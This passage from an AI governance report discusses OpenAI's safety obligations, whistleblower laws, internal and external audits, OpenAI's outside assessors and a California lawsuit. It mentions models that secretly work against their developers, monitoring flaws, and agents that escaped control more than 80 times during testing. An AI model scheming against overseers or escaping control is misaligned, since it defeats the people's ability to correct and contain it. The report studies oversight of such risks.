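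OpenAI has a stronger obligation that most of its competitors don't share. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), is that OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so the directors may not weigh a delay against lost sales. The agreements also confirm that the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Both states have an interest in protecting that authority, but the committee can use it only if someone tells it about a problem in time.

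Regulators also depend on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects employees who tell a regulator or their employer about a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, so a salesperson who learned that the chief executive had ignored the panel would get less protection. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns. Illinois also has confidential channels and protections for employees who raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

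### What auditors could catch in a rushed release

Internal auditors check whether a company followed its own process, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies commonly have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) describes how an AI company could do the same.

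Auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it, or the company's decisions, including who can approve a release and who can override an objection. Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings go out of date quickly and the work can delay a launch. Auditing decisions costs less, and the findings stay current longer because companies change their lines of authority less often than their models. It also best addresses commercial pressure. Gomez and colleagues saw advantages in having a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

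The EU Code requires companies to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, but lets them decide whether to set up an audit team.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for external audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which they consider the best current practice, auditors mostly assess one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They wanted the leading companies to move soon to the next level, where auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

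OpenAI's single week of tests before GPT-4o is a useful example of what each kind of auditor could catch.

| Question about the release | Internal auditor, working during the test week | External auditor, visiting once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Did the panel see the results before the decision? | Could check, and warn the board before launch | Could check the records months later |
| Was a week long enough? | Could report a breach only if the company had set a minimum | The same, but could compare the week with other companies' practice |
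| Did managers press testers to finish? | Could ask them, if they trusted a colleague with the answer | Could ask them, if the company allowed interviews |
| Did the model have a flaw that nobody found? | Probably could not tell | Could find it only by testing the model independently |

An internal auditor's great advantage is being able to warn the board before a launch. At Heron's company, the testers wanted eight more days, but the launch was on Thursday. An internal auditor could tell the board on Wednesday, while an external auditor who arrived in December could only report that the testers had not been given the extra time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A company releasing at that pace would launch about three between annual audits.

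Neither kind of auditor can fix a weak procedure by checking that people followed it. OpenAI had no minimum testing time in 2024, so an auditor could have given the launch a clean report as long as the team completed every required step. A board that wants auditors to catch rushed releases has to set a minimum testing time first.

### The White House Accord and OpenAI's assessors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

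OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to some researchers. OpenAI had used outside testers for years, but mostly to examine particular models and safeguards.

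| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, ending in two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run, while a second study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
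| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish what it learns |

Apollo's terms are the clearest about publication. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms improve on those of the trial review by METR and Redwood Research in July and August. The two groups wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what the company had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

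Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets a company with poor records keep a true claim out of the report.

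OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's assessors cannot read its internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said to "imagine being an 'employee'" under those rules.

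OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a reasonable defence of a first trial, but there were also no standards when Altman promised employee-like access.

The narrow scope is a bigger problem than the missing Slack access. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could examine one training run thoroughly and never learn that managers had cut short the tests for a different model. Transluce's planned second study, in early 2027, would come closest because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review does check whether the company followed its main procedures, but it doesn't provide the continuous,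 employee-level access that Anthropic pledged in September.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the agreements. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the company was negotiating at all after Altman's promise. By thezvi's account, OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information during outside safety work. Whether or not that was fair, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor. SB 53 gives them limited reassurance because it protects disclosures to regulators and employers but doesn't obviously cover a conversation with METR.

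### Box-ticking and dependence

Audits can become a ritual in which the auditor ticks off documents and nobody learns whether the system is safe. NASA's launch approvals had become such a ritual before the loss of Columbia. The Illinois audit is vulnerable to this because it tests compliance with a company's framework, and a vague framework is easy to comply with. If Heron's framework promises "appropriate" tests before release, an auditor will struggle to fail Heron as long as it ran some tests.

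Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own criteria and compare a company with the industry's best practice as well as its own policy. They also want a separate body to check auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from careless ones. This would help, although that body could fall into the same habit. A cheaper safeguard is to make auditors examine a few real decisions from start to finish. An auditor who follows one launch from the first test to the final approval is likely to notice if the panel received the results too late.

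The other objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. A company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and can choose a more lenient one next year. Refusing payment only partly solves this because, as METR acknowledged, an unpaid auditor still needs to be invited back. Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but after interest from such a large customer, Goodfire's investors may hope for another offer.

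An auditor's dependence on the company it audits is a good reason to change who appoints the auditor, but such audits are still worth doing. METR's researchers, for example, corrected OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies from picking auditors for their leniency, along with waiting periods for people who move between auditing and working for the companies. Illinois could go further before its first audits in 2028 by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting their fees from the companies, so that an auditor would lose nothing by writing a harsh report.

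### Enforcement so far

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

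No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued OpenAI and four competitors over similar incidents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

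Bonta based his two claims on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53, although it had been in force for more than ten months. One plausible reason is that the break-in fits SB 53's definition of an incident poorly, while a claim about misleading statements doesn't depend on that definition. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

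The penalties could be small or large, depending on how violations are counted. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The state could count violations in ways that produce a far larger sum, and it also wants any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct.

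An injunction could matter more than the fine, because a judge could order OpenAI to keep particular safeguards running during tests. The company would then need the court's permission to weaken them.
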